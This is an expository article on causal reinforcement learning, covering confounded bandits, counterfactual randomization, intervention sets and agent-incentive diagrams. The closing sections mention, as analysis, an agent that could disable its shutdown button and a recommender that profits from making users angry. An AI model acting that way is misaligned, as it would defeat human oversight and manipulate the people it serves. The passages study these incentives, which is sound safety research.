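# Elias Bareinboim's causal reinforcement learning program

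## What is causal reinforcement learning, and when does an agent need it?

Causal reinforcement learning is a field of artificial intelligence that combines two older fields, reinforcement learning and causal inference. Reinforcement learning studies how an agent can learn, largely by trial and error, to maximize its reward. Causal inference studies how to determine an action's effects from data and assumptions about what causes what. Elias Bareinboim, who directs the Causal Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at Columbia University, leads a research program that treats the two as one subject. He earned his doctorate in 2014 at the University of California, Los Angeles, under Judea Pearl, whose theory of causation provides the program's formal language. He worked at Purdue University before moving to Columbia in 2019.

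The program dates from 2015, when Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Pearl published a paper on bandits with unobserved confounders. A bandit is a repeated choice among a fixed set of actions, or arms, whose average rewards are unknown. An unobserved confounder is a hidden cause that affects both the action and its outcome. The paper's example was a casino whose slot machines exploit gamblers' unnoticed habits. In 2020, Bareinboim gave a tutorial on this and later work at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. In his slides, *Towards Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2020), he set out six open tasks for the new field. In the fullest statement of the program, *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee argue that every standard reinforcement learning problem already contains a causal model, usually an unstated one.

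In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes something about its environment, acts, and receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action from what the agent observes. In the usual textbook model, the Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend on the past only through the current state and action. An online learner tries actions and watches the results. An offline learner works from a fixed record of what another agent did, and researchers call that agent's policy the behavioral policy. Most of the dispute over whether agents need causal reasoning is about these records.

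### A clinic with a hidden cause

The program describes an environment as a structural causal model (SCM). An SCM consists of background variables that the learner cannot observe, variables that it can observe, a function for each observable variable that sets its value from its causes, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Which variables count as background depends on the observer, since a physician, for example, may know something about a patient that the learner never sees.

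Bareinboim and colleagues give a small example. A clinic offers two treatments, X = 0 and X = 1, and a patient either recovers (Y = 1) or does not. The background variable U is age, spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the harm from treatment 1 set at 0.1, the two functions are:

- X ← 1 if U < 0.8, and 0 otherwise
- Y ← 1 if U < 0.4 − 0.1X, and 0 otherwise

The physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients recover if their age is below 0.4 on treatment 0 or below 0.3 on treatment 1, so treatment 0 is at least as good for every patient.

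Treatment 1 looks much better than treatment 0 to a learner that sees the clinic's records without the patients' ages. Treatment 0 went only to patients older than 0.8, none of whom recovers under any treatment, so the average outcome after it, E[Y | X = 0], is 0. Treatment 1 went to the younger 80%, among whom the patients under 0.3 recovered, so E[Y | X = 1] is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375.

An intervention, written do(x), sets X from outside by replacing its function with the constant x and leaving every other function unchanged. If the clinic gave everyone treatment 0, 40% would recover, so E[Y | do(X = 0)] is 0.4. If it gave everyone treatment 1, 30% would recover, so E[Y | do(X = 1)] is 0.3. This reverses the ranking in the observed data, where the recovery rates are 0 for treatment 0 and 0.375 for treatment 1. The observed rates are misleading because the physicians' choice of treatment is correlated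 with age, and age affects recovery. A larger sample would not help, because even with a million patients the learner would only become more certain of the observed rates.

The learner never has the SCM. At best it has a causal diagram, a graph of which variables may directly affect which. The clinic's diagram has an arrow from X to Y and a two-headed dashed arrow between them for the hidden common cause. An arrow only allows for an effect, so the assumptions are in the arrows left out. This makes diagrams easier to defend than equations, but also much less informative. For example, the clinic's diagram fits just as well with a world in which treatment 1 helps and patients recover whenever U < 0.4 + 0.1X.

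Sometimes a diagram and the records are enough. If the records include the common cause Z, the learner can compare treatments within each group defined by Z and weight the results by each group's share of the population: E[Y | do(x)] = Σ E[Y | x, z] P(z), summed over z. This back-door adjustment requires every treatment to appear in every group. It would fail in this clinic even if the ages were restored to the records, because no patient over 0.8 received treatment 1 and no younger patient received treatment 0.

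### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers: seeing, doing, and imagining. Seeing covers what observing X suggests about Y. Doing covers what happens to Y if the agent sets X. Imagining covers counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened under a different action, given what did happen.

The clinic can illustrate the third layer. Suppose a trial assigns treatment 1 without regard to age, and a patient fails to recover. Would treatment 0 have worked? Treatment 1 fails for patients whose age is over 0.3, who make up 70% of the population. Treatment 0 would have cured those between 0.3 and 0.4, who make up 10% of the population, so the probability that it would have cured this patient is one in seven.

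Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved the Causal Hierarchy Theorem in 2020. It states that for almost every SCM, the information in a lower layer does not determine the answers in a higher layer. The exceptions form a set of measure zero. In the tutorial, Bareinboim gives the corollary that answering a question at one layer requires knowledge from that layer or above.

The clinic example illustrates both steps up. In a second clinic, physicians choose by an 80/20 lottery, treatment 0 never works, and treatment 1 works for a random 37.5% of patients. Its records match the first clinic's exactly, but here treatment 1 really is the better choice, so a learner cannot work out how to act from the records alone. For the step from doing to imagining, suppose treatment 1 in the first clinic cured the patients over 0.7 instead of those under 0.3. Recovery rates in a randomized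 trial would still be 0.4 for treatment 0 and 0.3 for treatment 1. But treatment 0 would have saved four in seven of the patients whom treatment 1 failed, up from one in seven.

The theorem limits what data can establish without assumptions, but it does not show how often confounding occurs in practice. The lottery clinic has no confounder, so its records can be taken at face value. But a learner would still need to be told about the lottery, because it cannot be inferred from the records.

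### How the program frames a decision

Bareinboim and colleagues build their framework on the causal decision model, which consists of an environment (a structural causal model, or SCM), a policy space and a reward function. The policy space specifies which variables the agent can control and what it can observe when it sets each one. The reward function scores the outcomes. The best policy is the one in the policy space with the highest expected reward in that environment.

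Treating the policy space as a separate ingredient matters because the choice of policy space can change how well an agent does even when the environment and the reward stay the same. In one of their examples, a patient goes through two stages of treatment, and the final outcome is good exactly when the second treatment differs from the patient's initial condition, which is determined by a coin flip. A policy that bases the second treatment on the initial condition can succeed every time, while one that uses only the current condition succeeds half the time, because in this example the current condition gives no information about the initial one.

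A planner who knows the SCM can solve such a model directly. A learner does not know it, so the authors replace the environment with two things that a learner could have: a learning regime (does the data come from seeing or from doing?) and a set of structural assumptions, such as a causal diagram. Varying these ingredients generates the program's list of tasks. The CausalAI Laboratory's page *Causal Reinforcement Learning* catalogues nine:

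1. Offline-to-online learning: combining records of others' behavior with the agent's own experiments.
2. When and where to intervene: using the causal diagram to narrow down which variables are worth controlling.
3. Counterfactual decision-making: choosing in the light of the action the agent was about to take.
4. Generalizability and robustness: carrying a policy into a new environment that shares some mechanisms with the old one, a question known as transportability.
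5. Learning causal models: recovering the diagram from observation and experiment together.
6. Causal imitation learning: learning from an expert whose reward the learner does not know.
7. Causal curriculum learning: altering the target task to make a sequence of training tasks.
8. Causal reward shaping: adding reward signals learned from confounded records.
9. Causal game theory: finding equilibria among several agents when confounders are present.

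The first six come from the 2020 tutorial, and the other three are later additions. In imitation learning, the expert may see more than the learner does. For example, a driver brakes at the tail light ahead, but the drone footage used for training does not show tail lights. Bareinboim and colleagues gave a graphical condition for when copying can still match the expert's performance.

The nine tasks share a language more than a method. In *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 survey from outside Bareinboim's laboratory, Deng, Jiang and colleagues complained that the field lacked clarity and called causal modeling "more of a mindset than a specific problem setting or solution." A practical reader still needs to know when that mindset changes the answer.

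### When ordinary reinforcement learning is enough

Oliver Schulte of Simon Fraser University and Pascal Poupart of the University of Waterloo argue in *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (2025) that the answer depends on whether the learning agent could itself execute the behavioral policy. It can if its own observations include "all observations used by the behavioral policy." In that case, ordinary conditional probabilities are causal, and the learner can estimate expected rewards from them in the traditional way. Otherwise, those estimates may be misleading.

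An earlier version of the paper, Schulte and Poupart's *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024), has the formal statement. Split the state of the environment into an observed part o and a hidden part z. The behavioral policy π is executable if, at every time t,

π(aₜ | zₜ, o up to t, earlier actions) = π(aₜ | o up to t, earlier actions).

Once the learner knows the history of observations and actions, the hidden state doesn't help it predict the next action any better. So P(r | o, a) = P(r | o, do(a)) for rewards, and the same equality holds for next states and long-run action values. This is because seeing an action differs from imposing it only in that a seen action is evidence about its causes, and a learner that already observes those causes gets no extra evidence from the action.

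Their running example is ice hockey. Half of all players and half of all goalies are healthy. A player near the goal shoots only if he is healthy, and scores only if he shoots, is healthy and faces an unhealthy goalie. A coach who studies match data, which omit health, sees that shots from near the goal score half the time. He orders all his players to shoot whenever they get close, and they score a quarter of the time, because half of them are now shooting injured. The third layer concerns what would have happened if a player who held back near the goal had shot instead. He would have had no chance of scoring, since holding back shows that he was injured. For the athlete, who knows his own health, the scoring rates for observed and ordered shots are both one half.

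The condition holds in much of ordinary practice. It holds in online learning, where the agent generates its own data, even if it sometimes explores by choosing at random. It holds in on-policy learning, where the policy being evaluated produced the data. It also holds offline when nothing is hidden, as in AlphaGo's first training phase, which used records of human Go games, where both players see the whole board. It fails in offline learning when a hidden part of the state influenced the actions in the data, and in imitation learning when the demonstrator sees more than the agent. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), another outside survey, draws the same distinction: seeing and doing agree in a partially observable problem without confounding, but differ when there are hidden confounders.

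Schulte and Poupart make one exception for online learners, who need a causal model to answer questions in hindsight. Suppose a healthy player near the goal passes, and his team then scores. Would he have scored by shooting? The goal shows that the goalie was unhealthy, so he certainly would have, whereas before the pass the best estimate was one half. Without a causal model, the player can't get that answer from any conditional probability based on his own experience. In the slides for a talk on the paper, Schulte conceded that the use of such questions is unclear, since an agent doesn't know future outcomes when it decides, though one proposal is to use them to generate extra training data.

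Bareinboim and colleagues make a stronger claim, that causal knowledge is "indispensable" for learning an optimal policy in an unknown environment. Their example is a Markov decision process, the model that most practitioners treat as safe. A manager restocks a store, and hidden operating errors affect both his orders and the store's profits. In the records, the store makes a profit on one day in ten, regardless of the stock level or the order. If an agent sets the orders instead, the store makes a profit on 82% of days under one simple rule and on 18% under the opposite rule. The records satisfy the Markov property but give no reason to prefer either rule. Bareinboim and colleagues also prove that for any model with this causal diagram, there is another with the same observed transitions and rewards in which actions have different effects.

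All of this is correct, but it contradicts Schulte and Poupart less than the word "indispensable" suggests. Bareinboim and colleagues count the learning regime as causal knowledge, so an agent that knows only that its data came from its own interventions already has what it needs. Their table of tasks lists online learning with no structural assumptions. For offline learning they require "no unmeasured confounder", which means that the observed causes of each action must be in the learner's recorded history and the remaining causes must be independent of everything else in the system. This is nearly the same as the executability condition, written in different notation. The two groups agree on the mathematics, and Schulte and Poupart's test is more useful for the narrow question of when conditional probabilities are safe to use.

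The better argument for the program is that settings that are safe from confounding are often unavailable or wasteful. Bareinboim acknowledged in 2020 that online learning is robust to unobserved confounders, but noted that experiments can be expensive or impossible. A hospital cannot try every drug on every patient, but it has years of records it could use. Causal knowledge can also help an online learner in ways unrelated to confounding. *Integrating Causal DAGs in Deep RL*, by Xu, Maasch and Gan, uses a causal diagram over time to construct the smallest description of the state that satisfies the Markov property. Most earlier work assumed this had already been done.

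Schulte and Poupart's case for online learning also rests on a disputable assumption, that an agent is "transparent to itself" and so observes the causes of its own actions. This is reasonable for a program that picks moves from a screen of pixels, but much less so for people. Bareinboim and colleagues cite neuroscience research suggesting that subconscious activity shapes a decision seconds before the person is aware of making it. The gamblers in the 2015 casino example were learning online, from their own play, without knowing what influenced their choices.

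## How should an agent choose when hidden causes affect both its choices and its rewards?

The greedy casino, the program's standard example of a confounded bandit, first appeared in Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl's *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015). A gambler arrives at one of two paired slot machines and either stays there (X = 1) or switches to its neighbor (X = 0). His inclination depends on whether he is drunk and whether the machine in front of him is blinking, though he is not thinking about either. Sober gamblers avoid a blinking machine and drunk ones prefer it. The casino learned this from customer research. Its new machines can detect drunkenness, and it sets the payouts so that whichever machine the gambler is inclined to play pays least.

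The four situations are equally likely:

| Gambler | Machine he arrives at | Intended action | Wins if he follows it | Wins if he goes against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Quiet | Stay | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Switch | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | Quiet | Switch | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk | Blinking | Stay | 20% | 40% |

On either machine, gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on average, and they would win 45% of the time by going against it.

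The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. State inspectors check this by paying players to use a machine picked at random. A random pick matches the player's inclination half the time, so for either machine

E[Y | do(x)] = ½ × 0.15 + ½ × 0.45 = 0.30,

and the casino passes. The inspectors have measured the effect of each machine correctly, but their figure is twice what ordinary customers win.

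An ordinary bandit algorithm has the same problem as the inspectors. It keeps an average reward for each machine, and because it picks machines without regard to the gambler's inclination, both averages settle at 0.30. More rounds don't break the tie. Neither does watching other customers, who win 15% of the time on both machines. The only clue is that the win rates differ between the two sets of data, which would not happen without a confounder.

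The same problem arises when the machines have different win rates. In a second casino from the 2015 paper, customers who choose for themselves win 40% of the time on the first machine and 15% on the second, but when machines are assigned at random, they win 35% and 37.5%. The observational data therefore favor the first machine, while the experimental data favor the second. A gambler does better than sticking with either machine by always playing the one he is not inclined to play, which wins 45% of the time.

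### Using the intended action

The remedy is to treat the intended action as evidence about the hidden cause. Write x′ for the intended action and x for the executed action. An ordinary bandit algorithm looks for the x that maximizes E[Y | do(x)]. Under the counterfactual decision criterion, the agent instead chooses, for each x′, the x that maximizes

E[Y_x | X′ = x′],

the average reward from executing x on the occasions when the agent was about to do x′. A gambler who is about to stay compares 0.15 for staying with 0.45 for switching, and switches. One who is about to switch stays. Even a gambler who knew about the drunkenness and the blinking could do no better, since going against the inclination pays more in all four situations.

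Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the best policy of this kind is never worse than the best ordinary one. The reason is visible in the formula that links the two criteria:

E[Y | do(x)] = Σ P(x′) E[Y_x | x′], summed over x′.

An ordinary policy must use the same x in every term of the sum, while a counterfactual policy can pick the best x for each term. A counterfactual policy can also ignore the intention and act as any ordinary policy would. Without an unobserved confounder, the intended action carries no information about the reward that x would bring, so every term has the same best action and the best policies of both kinds do equally well.

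Confounding is necessary for a gain but does not guarantee one. The clinic in the previous section is confounded, yet treatment 0 is at least as good as treatment 1 for every patient, so using a physician's intention could not improve on giving everyone treatment 0. There is a gain only when the best action depends on the intention. Bareinboim and colleagues go beyond their theorem when they write that agents using ordinary randomization are suboptimal "in almost all cases".

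The criterion extends to sequences of decisions, where the agent considers both the current state and the intended action. In the store example from the previous section, the best rule based on the stock level alone makes a profit on 82% of days. A system that sees what the manager is about to order and always does the opposite makes a profit on 90%.

### Learning by interruption

To apply the criterion, an agent needs an estimate of E[Y_x | x′] for every pair of actions. Where x and x′ are the same, this is simply the average reward that an observer would record, 0.15 in the casino. With only two actions, the formula above then gives the rest. For switching when inclined to stay, it is

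(0.30 − 0.5 × 0.15) / 0.5 = 0.45.

So the inspectors could have uncovered the scheme by combining their trial results with what they saw over a few evenings of watching, without asking anyone what they intended to do. With three or more actions, the formula has too many unknowns, and the agent needs new data.

Counterfactual randomization supplies it:

1. Let the decision-maker deliberate, and interrupt just before the action.
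2. Record the intended action x′.
3. Choose the executed action x at random and carry it out.
4. Record the reward together with both x′ and x.

The average reward for each combination of x′ and x is a consistent estimate of E[Y_x | x′]. An ordinary randomized trial skips the second step, so it pools cases where the random choice matched the intention with cases where it didn't, averaging 0.15 and 0.45 to 0.30.

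Pure randomization wastes rounds on actions that are clearly bad. Ctf-UCB, the program's adaptive version, modifies a standard bandit algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound), which favors actions that have either yielded high rewards or been tried few times. Ctf-UCB runs a separate copy of UCB for each intended action. Suppose the agent has intended action x′ in n rounds, and the algorithm executed x in m of them. The score for x is its average reward in those m rounds plus √(2 ln n / m), and the algorithm executes the action with the highest score.

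With K actions, the regret of Ctf-UCB after T rounds is at most C·K·√(T log T), where C is a constant. This comes from adding the bounds for the K copies. A copy that has run for n rounds has a regret of at most about √(K n log T), and the total is largest when the rounds divide evenly among the copies. The bound grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. In the casino, an ordinary algorithm keeps losing 0.15 per round, the difference between 0.45 and 0.30. When Bareinboim and colleagues simulated 1,000 rounds of the casino 1,000 times, the regret of ordinary UCB grew linearly, and that of Ctf-UCB was significantly lower.

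Their paper contains two numerical slips. Example 53 gives the payout from randomized play as 0.15, but the paper's own equation 327 gives 0.30. The paper also states that in some environment any ordinary algorithm loses at least 0.5 per round, and a footnote cites the casino example for the construction, but the loss in that example is only 0.15. The statement is still true. If gamblers always won by going against their inclination and always lost by following it, random play would win half the time and the loss would be 0.5. The corresponding figure for sequential problems, 0.08 per step, does match the store example, where it is the difference between 90% and 82%.

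### Is this just a contextual bandit?

In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some relevant information before each choice, and standard algorithms for such problems already exist. In the published reviews of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* from NIPS, a machine-learning conference, a reviewer objected that if one can measure the player's intention, "this problem is 'just' a contextual bandit". The authors largely agreed, replying that contextual algorithms can solve the problem by treating the intention as context, and that this was "the essence of what we are proposing". They claimed credit for separating intended from executed actions, and for showing how to use records of other players to give a bandit algorithm a head start.

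Simulations by Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl support the objection. Over 1,000 rounds in the casino, Thompson sampling, another standard bandit algorithm, had an average regret of 150 when it ignored the intention. Regret fell to 11 when the algorithm treated the intention as ordinary context, and to 0.9 in their causal version. Recording the intention therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The rest is hard to credit to causal reasoning because, as the reviewer had complained, the causal version also started with the win rates of ordinary customers, which the contextual version did not use.

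In 2026, Bareinboim and colleagues further replied that a context is present whether the agent observes or experiments, but an ordinary experiment overrides the agent's intended action and leaves no record of it. This explains well why bandit researchers had not thought to record the intended action. Once it is recorded, though, the learning problem is a contextual one, and the proof for Ctf-UCB treats it that way, so the contribution is to show which data are worth collecting.

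An intention is also harder to identify than most contexts. People change their minds while deliberating, and Bareinboim and colleagues count only the final choice before the action as the intention. But a gambler who has learned that his inclinations lose money may start to form the opposite ones, and if he then followed a rule that reverses them, he would return to the losing machine. The method works only while intentions arise the same way they did when the agent collected its data.

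The intentions in the worked examples of confounded decisions belong to people, such as the gambler or the store manager, and it is less clear what an intended action would be in an artificial agent. The obvious counterpart is the action that a program's existing policy proposes before a second decision rule reviews it. The proposal is informative only if the policy uses information that the second rule lacks. If both have the same inputs, the proposal adds nothing and the counterfactual criterion reduces to the ordinary one. A supervising program that receives only a summary of a camera image could learn something from the proposal of a network that processes the whole image, but an engineer could often give the supervising program the image itself. Nobody can do the same with the hidden causes of a person's hunch, so the method suits human decision-makers better than artificial ones.

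### Which counterfactuals can an experiment reach?

Researchers had generally assumed that no experiment could sample a counterfactual distribution directly. In *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2007), Shpitser and Pearl observed that no experiment can both give a person a treatment and withhold it. Counterfactual randomization gets around this by recording what the person was about to choose. It relies on the assumption that the person would have made that choice if they had not been interrupted.

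Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, worked out the limits of such methods. They call a distribution realizable if an experimenter can draw samples from it by physically acting on one unit, such as a patient or a round of play, at a time. The main constraint is that each unit can go through each causal mechanism only once, so a patient who has responded to a drug cannot go back and respond to a placebo instead.

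They also allow a more flexible kind of intervention, which changes the value of a variable that one mechanism receives without changing it for the others. Suppose a college uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another to screen them for scholarships, and both models can infer race only from the applicant's name. The college can submit the same application to the two models under different names and observe an admission decision for one apparent race and a scholarship decision for another. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated 1,000 pairs of models trained to meet a fairness standard based on ordinary interventions, and nearly half still discriminated by more than their 5% threshold. Models trained on the counterfactual measure almost always stayed within that threshold.

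Their algorithm takes a causal diagram and a list of what the experimenter can do, and determines whether a given distribution is realizable. If the experimenter can alter every input to every mechanism separately, a distribution is realizable exactly when none of the variables it depends on has to arise under two different conditions. The casino distribution meets this condition, because the intended action arises naturally and the reward arises only under the executed action. The joint distribution of a patient's outcomes under two treatments does not, because the same outcome would have to arise under both treatments.

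This means no experiment can answer the clinic's question from the previous section, whether treatment 0 would have worked for a patient whom treatment 1 failed. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) has a similar case, the probability that physical activity is both necessary and sufficient to cause diabetes in a given person. No trial can measure this probability, though researchers may have good reason to assume it is zero.

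More elaborate counterfactuals can also lead to better decisions. In another example from Raghavan and Bareinboim, a social media user chooses each evening between her phone and her computer, and wants to stay within her own time limit. She succeeds on 65% of evenings by following her inclination and on 70% by choosing at random. Taking her inclination into account raises her success rate to 75%. She reaches 80% if, before deciding, she also logs in on a randomly chosen device to see which advertisements appear. In simulations, an algorithm that treated the inclination and the advertisements only as extra context had much higher regret. The contextual-bandit objection is therefore weaker here than in the casino.

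All of this requires a causal diagram and a practical way to intervene this precisely. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) extends bandits to counterfactual actions of this kind but starts from an explicit list of what the experimenter can do, because "a mathematically defined counterfactual need not be experimentally available".

### What an autonomous system gives up

Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, applied these ideas to a human and an automated agent with different sensory capabilities. The human may respond to something the agent's sensors miss. If so, a fully autonomous system that discards the human's intended action can lose reward, and further training will not recover that loss because the system never receives the missing information.

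Bareinboim and colleagues treat this as a planning problem. At each step, the system looks at the current state and decides whether to consult the human, which it may do at most a fraction δ of the time. A car, for example, might be allowed to ask its driver for input during no more than 10% of a journey. Finding the best such policy is a polynomial optimization problem, which is harder than ordinary planning. They solved it approximately for the store with limits of 10%, 50% and 90%, and the reward rose from near the autonomous level to near the level of constant consultation. Consulting the manager raises that day's chance of a profit from 82% to 90%, so doing so one day in ten raises the overall rate only to 82.8%.

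They conclude that a system should keep consulting human intuition whenever that intuition draws on relevant information, even after the agent has finished learning. This is a sound reason to consult people, but it supports much less than "human in the loop" usually implies. In the store, the best policy is to do the opposite of what the manager intends, every day. The manager contributes information but has no authority. A reliably wrong manager is as useful to the system as a reliably right one, and either becomes redundant once the owner installs a sensor for the hidden operating errors. The argument also doesn't support the reasons for human control that are missing from the reward function, such as being able to stop a system or hold someone responsible for its actions.

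The theorem also doesn't imply that decisions improve when a person has the final say. Sele and Chugunova (2024) report in *Putting a Human in the Loop* that human involvement made people more willing to use automated decision-making but made the decisions less accurate. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn policymakers against adding a person to fix an algorithm's flaws. Neither work conflicts with the theorem, which leaves the final decision to the algorithm.

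## Where should an agent intervene, and what does the answer say about its incentives?

The gambler in the casino had only one thing to decide. When an agent can control several variables, controlling all of them looks like the safe choice, since the agent can then pick the best combination. In 2018, Lee and Bareinboim, in *Structural Causal Bandits*, showed that this strategy can fail permanently. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the problem with two fair coins. One coin sets X₁, and the other, U, is hidden:

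- X₁ ← the first coin
- X₂ ← X₁ ⊕ U
- Y ← X₂ ⊕ U

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or": the result is 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they match.

An agent that sets both X₁ and X₂ earns 0.5 on average, however long it learns, because Y then depends on whether its chosen X₂ differs from U, a coin flip it can't see. An agent that sets only X₁ = 1 earns 1 every time, because X₂ becomes 1 ⊕ U and the U in the equation for Y cancels the U in X₂. Setting X₂ directly prevents this cancellation because X₂ no longer varies with U.

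If the last line is instead Y ← X₂ + U, setting X₂ = 1 earns 1.5 on average, while setting X₁ to either value earns 1. Both versions have the same causal diagram, with arrows from X₁ to X₂ and from X₂ to Y, and a dashed arrow between X₂ and Y for the hidden coin. So the diagram alone does not always determine which variable to control, though it can rule out some options.

### Narrowing the options

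The agent in this example has nine arms. It can do nothing, set X₁ in two ways, set X₂ in two ways, or set both in four ways.

Some arms are redundant. A minimal intervention set is a set of variables with no smaller subset that gives the same expected reward in every SCM compatible with the diagram. A set is minimal if each of its variables has a directed path to Y that avoids the others. The pair {X₁, X₂} is not minimal because X₁ affects Y only through X₂, so the pair's four arms can be removed, leaving five.

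Doing nothing is not redundant in this sense, but another option is always at least as good. If the agent leaves X₁ alone, its expected reward is

E[Y] = Σ E[Y | do(x₁)] P(x₁), summed over x₁.

This is a weighted average of the rewards from the two settings of X₁, so it can't exceed the better of them. That leaves four arms, two for X₁ and two for X₂. Each variable alone forms a possibly-optimal minimal intervention set (POMIS), meaning a minimal set whose best setting beats that of every other minimal set in at least one SCM compatible with the diagram. The best arm sets X₁ in the first version of the example and X₂ in the second.

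Lee and Bareinboim's procedure finds every POMIS from the diagram, without any data. When the agent can control everything except Y, it tests a candidate set as follows:

1. Delete all arrows into the candidate set, including dashed ones, and drop any variable that can no longer affect Y.
2. Start a "territory" that contains only Y.
3. Add every variable that shares a hidden cause with a member of the territory, along with its descendants. Repeat until nothing changes.
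4. List the variables outside the territory that have an arrow into it. These form its border.

The candidate set is a POMIS exactly when it equals the border. For the empty set, which means doing nothing, the territory grows from Y to include X₂ and the border is {X₁}, so the empty set is not a POMIS. For {X₁}, the border is also {X₁}, so {X₁} is a POMIS. For {X₂}, the first step deletes the dashed arrow, so the territory stays at Y and the border is {X₂}, which makes {X₂} a POMIS too.

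The variables inside a territory respond to hidden causes that they share with Y, directly or through a chain, and in some environments that response produces the best reward. Doing nothing can therefore be a POMIS. In the clinic from the first section, treatment and recovery share a hidden cause, so the territory covers both and the border is empty. In some clinics with that diagram, the physicians' own choices would beat any fixed treatment. As in the casino, the natural choice carries information. The agent can preserve it by recording that choice before overriding it, or by leaving the variable alone. Park and Lee combine the two approaches in *Counterfactual Structural Causal Bandits* by adding counterfactual actions to the list of arms.

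Bareinboim and colleagues tested four agents on a problem with six variables, three of which the agents could control. They averaged each agent's regret after 10,000 rounds over 2,000 simulations. An agent that tried every combination had a regret of 656. Restricting it to minimal intervention sets cut this to 467, and restricting it to POMISs cut it to 359. A fourth agent reached 281 by also pooling data across arms. Pooling works because an intervention leaves the other mechanisms unchanged, so data from one arm can help estimate the reward of another.

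These gains in speed are useful, but the agent that tried everything would also have found the best arm in the end. The permanent failure in the coin example comes from never trying partial interventions, and an agent can avoid it without a diagram if it can test the extra arms. With ten binary variables, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, arms. A NeurIPS reviewer of the 2018 paper also noted that other approaches could sometimes test fewer arms.

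The simulated agents also had the correct diagram. Real agents often don't, as Park, Arditi and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Structural Causal Bandits under Markov Equivalence*. They instead give the agent a partial ancestral graph, which represents all the diagrams that imply the same conditional independences in observational data and leaves open where those diagrams differ. Their method identifies the actions that could be optimal given this graph.

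How much this helps depends on how much of the causal structure the graph determines. The coin example's diagram implies no independences among X₁, X₂ and Y, so its partial ancestral graph does not determine the direction of any arrow, and all nine arms could again be optimal. The data from these particular coins would even be misleading, because X₂ is statistically independent of X₁ even though X₁ causes it.

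### What should the agent observe?

So far the agent has set variables to constants. Lee and Bareinboim's *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies* (2020) also lets it choose what to observe. A mixed policy specifies which variables to control and, for each, which other variables to observe first.

Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with one observable signal, C, which is a fair coin. The reward is 1 if C = 1 or if X₂ matches a second, hidden coin. Left alone, X₂ matches the hidden coin whenever X₁ equals C, which happens 80% of the time without intervention. A standard contextual bandit observes C and controls both X₁ and X₂. It earns 0.75 on average because it gets the reward whenever C = 1 but has to guess the hidden coin when C = 0. Doing nothing would earn 0.9. The best policy controls only X₁ and sets it equal to C, which earns 1.

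The diagram for this example allows 15 combinations of what to control and what to observe. Only two have no redundancy and could be optimal: controlling X₁ after seeing C, and controlling X₂ after seeing C. In simulations, an agent restricted to these two had an average regret of 50, compared with 1,135 for one that tried all 15. The contextual bandit's regret was 3,198 and still growing, because the best policy was not among its options.

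An observation can be redundant even when controllers use it to coordinate. If two controllers coordinate using the same irrelevant signal, they could do just as well by agreeing in advance to act as if it always had its most favorable value, so neither needs to see it. Lee and Bareinboim give a graphical test that detects many such cases. Nobody has a complete test for mixed policies with observations.

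### From good decisions to incentives

Knowing what an agent must observe or control to earn the most reward also helps to predict what a well-trained agent will do. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, developed this use of causal models at DeepMind, Oxford and other institutions. They work with causal influence diagrams, which are causal diagrams with marked decision and utility variables. Utility here means the agent's reward. For a diagram with one decision, they define four concepts and give a graphical test for each:

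| Concept | Question about a variable X | What the diagram must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Could the agent earn more by seeing X before it decides? | A connection between X and the reward that remains once the agent knows its decision and its other observations |
| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy respond to changes in X? | A directed path from X to the decision, ending in a useful observation |
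| Value of control | Could the agent earn more if it also chose how X is set? | A directed path from X to the reward, after removing useless observations |
| Instrumental control incentive | Does the agent's influence on X, through its decision, affect its reward? | A directed path from the decision to X and on to the reward |

An observation is useless if it carries no further information about the reward once the agent knows its decision and everything else it observes.

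A variable can have a response incentive without having value of information. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which high school a student attends, and the school influences later grades. Race has no value of information because adding it wouldn't improve a prediction that already uses the school. But there is a response incentive on race because any optimal predictor uses the school, so its prediction would change if a change of race had led to a different school. Gender has no response incentive because it doesn't affect grades in this example. Removing the school from the inputs removes the incentive on race.

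A response incentive can also be desirable. Everitt and colleagues suggest that designers may want an AI system to have one on its shutdown button. The incentive would be necessary for reliable shutdown but not sufficient, because the definition requires only that the decision change when someone presses the button, and an agent that responded by disabling the button would satisfy it.

### A recommender that changes its users

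The fourth concept, the instrumental control incentive, is the most relevant to manipulation. Everitt and colleagues consider a system that chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for each click. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. Because of this second path, the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on opinions.

Some invented numbers show how the definition works. Suppose a calm user clicks on 50% of calm posts and 40% of inflammatory ones. A feed of inflammatory posts makes her angry, and she then clicks on 70% of them. The optimal policy is to show inflammatory posts. To find out how much of its reward depends on changing her, compare E[Y] with

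E[Y_{O_d}],

the expected clicks on the posts actually shown if her opinions O were those that another feed, d, would have produced. If d is the calm feed, this is 0.4, compared with 0.7 in reality. The two differ, so there is an instrumental control incentive. In fact, the inflammatory feed's whole advantage comes from making her angry, since she liked it less to begin with.

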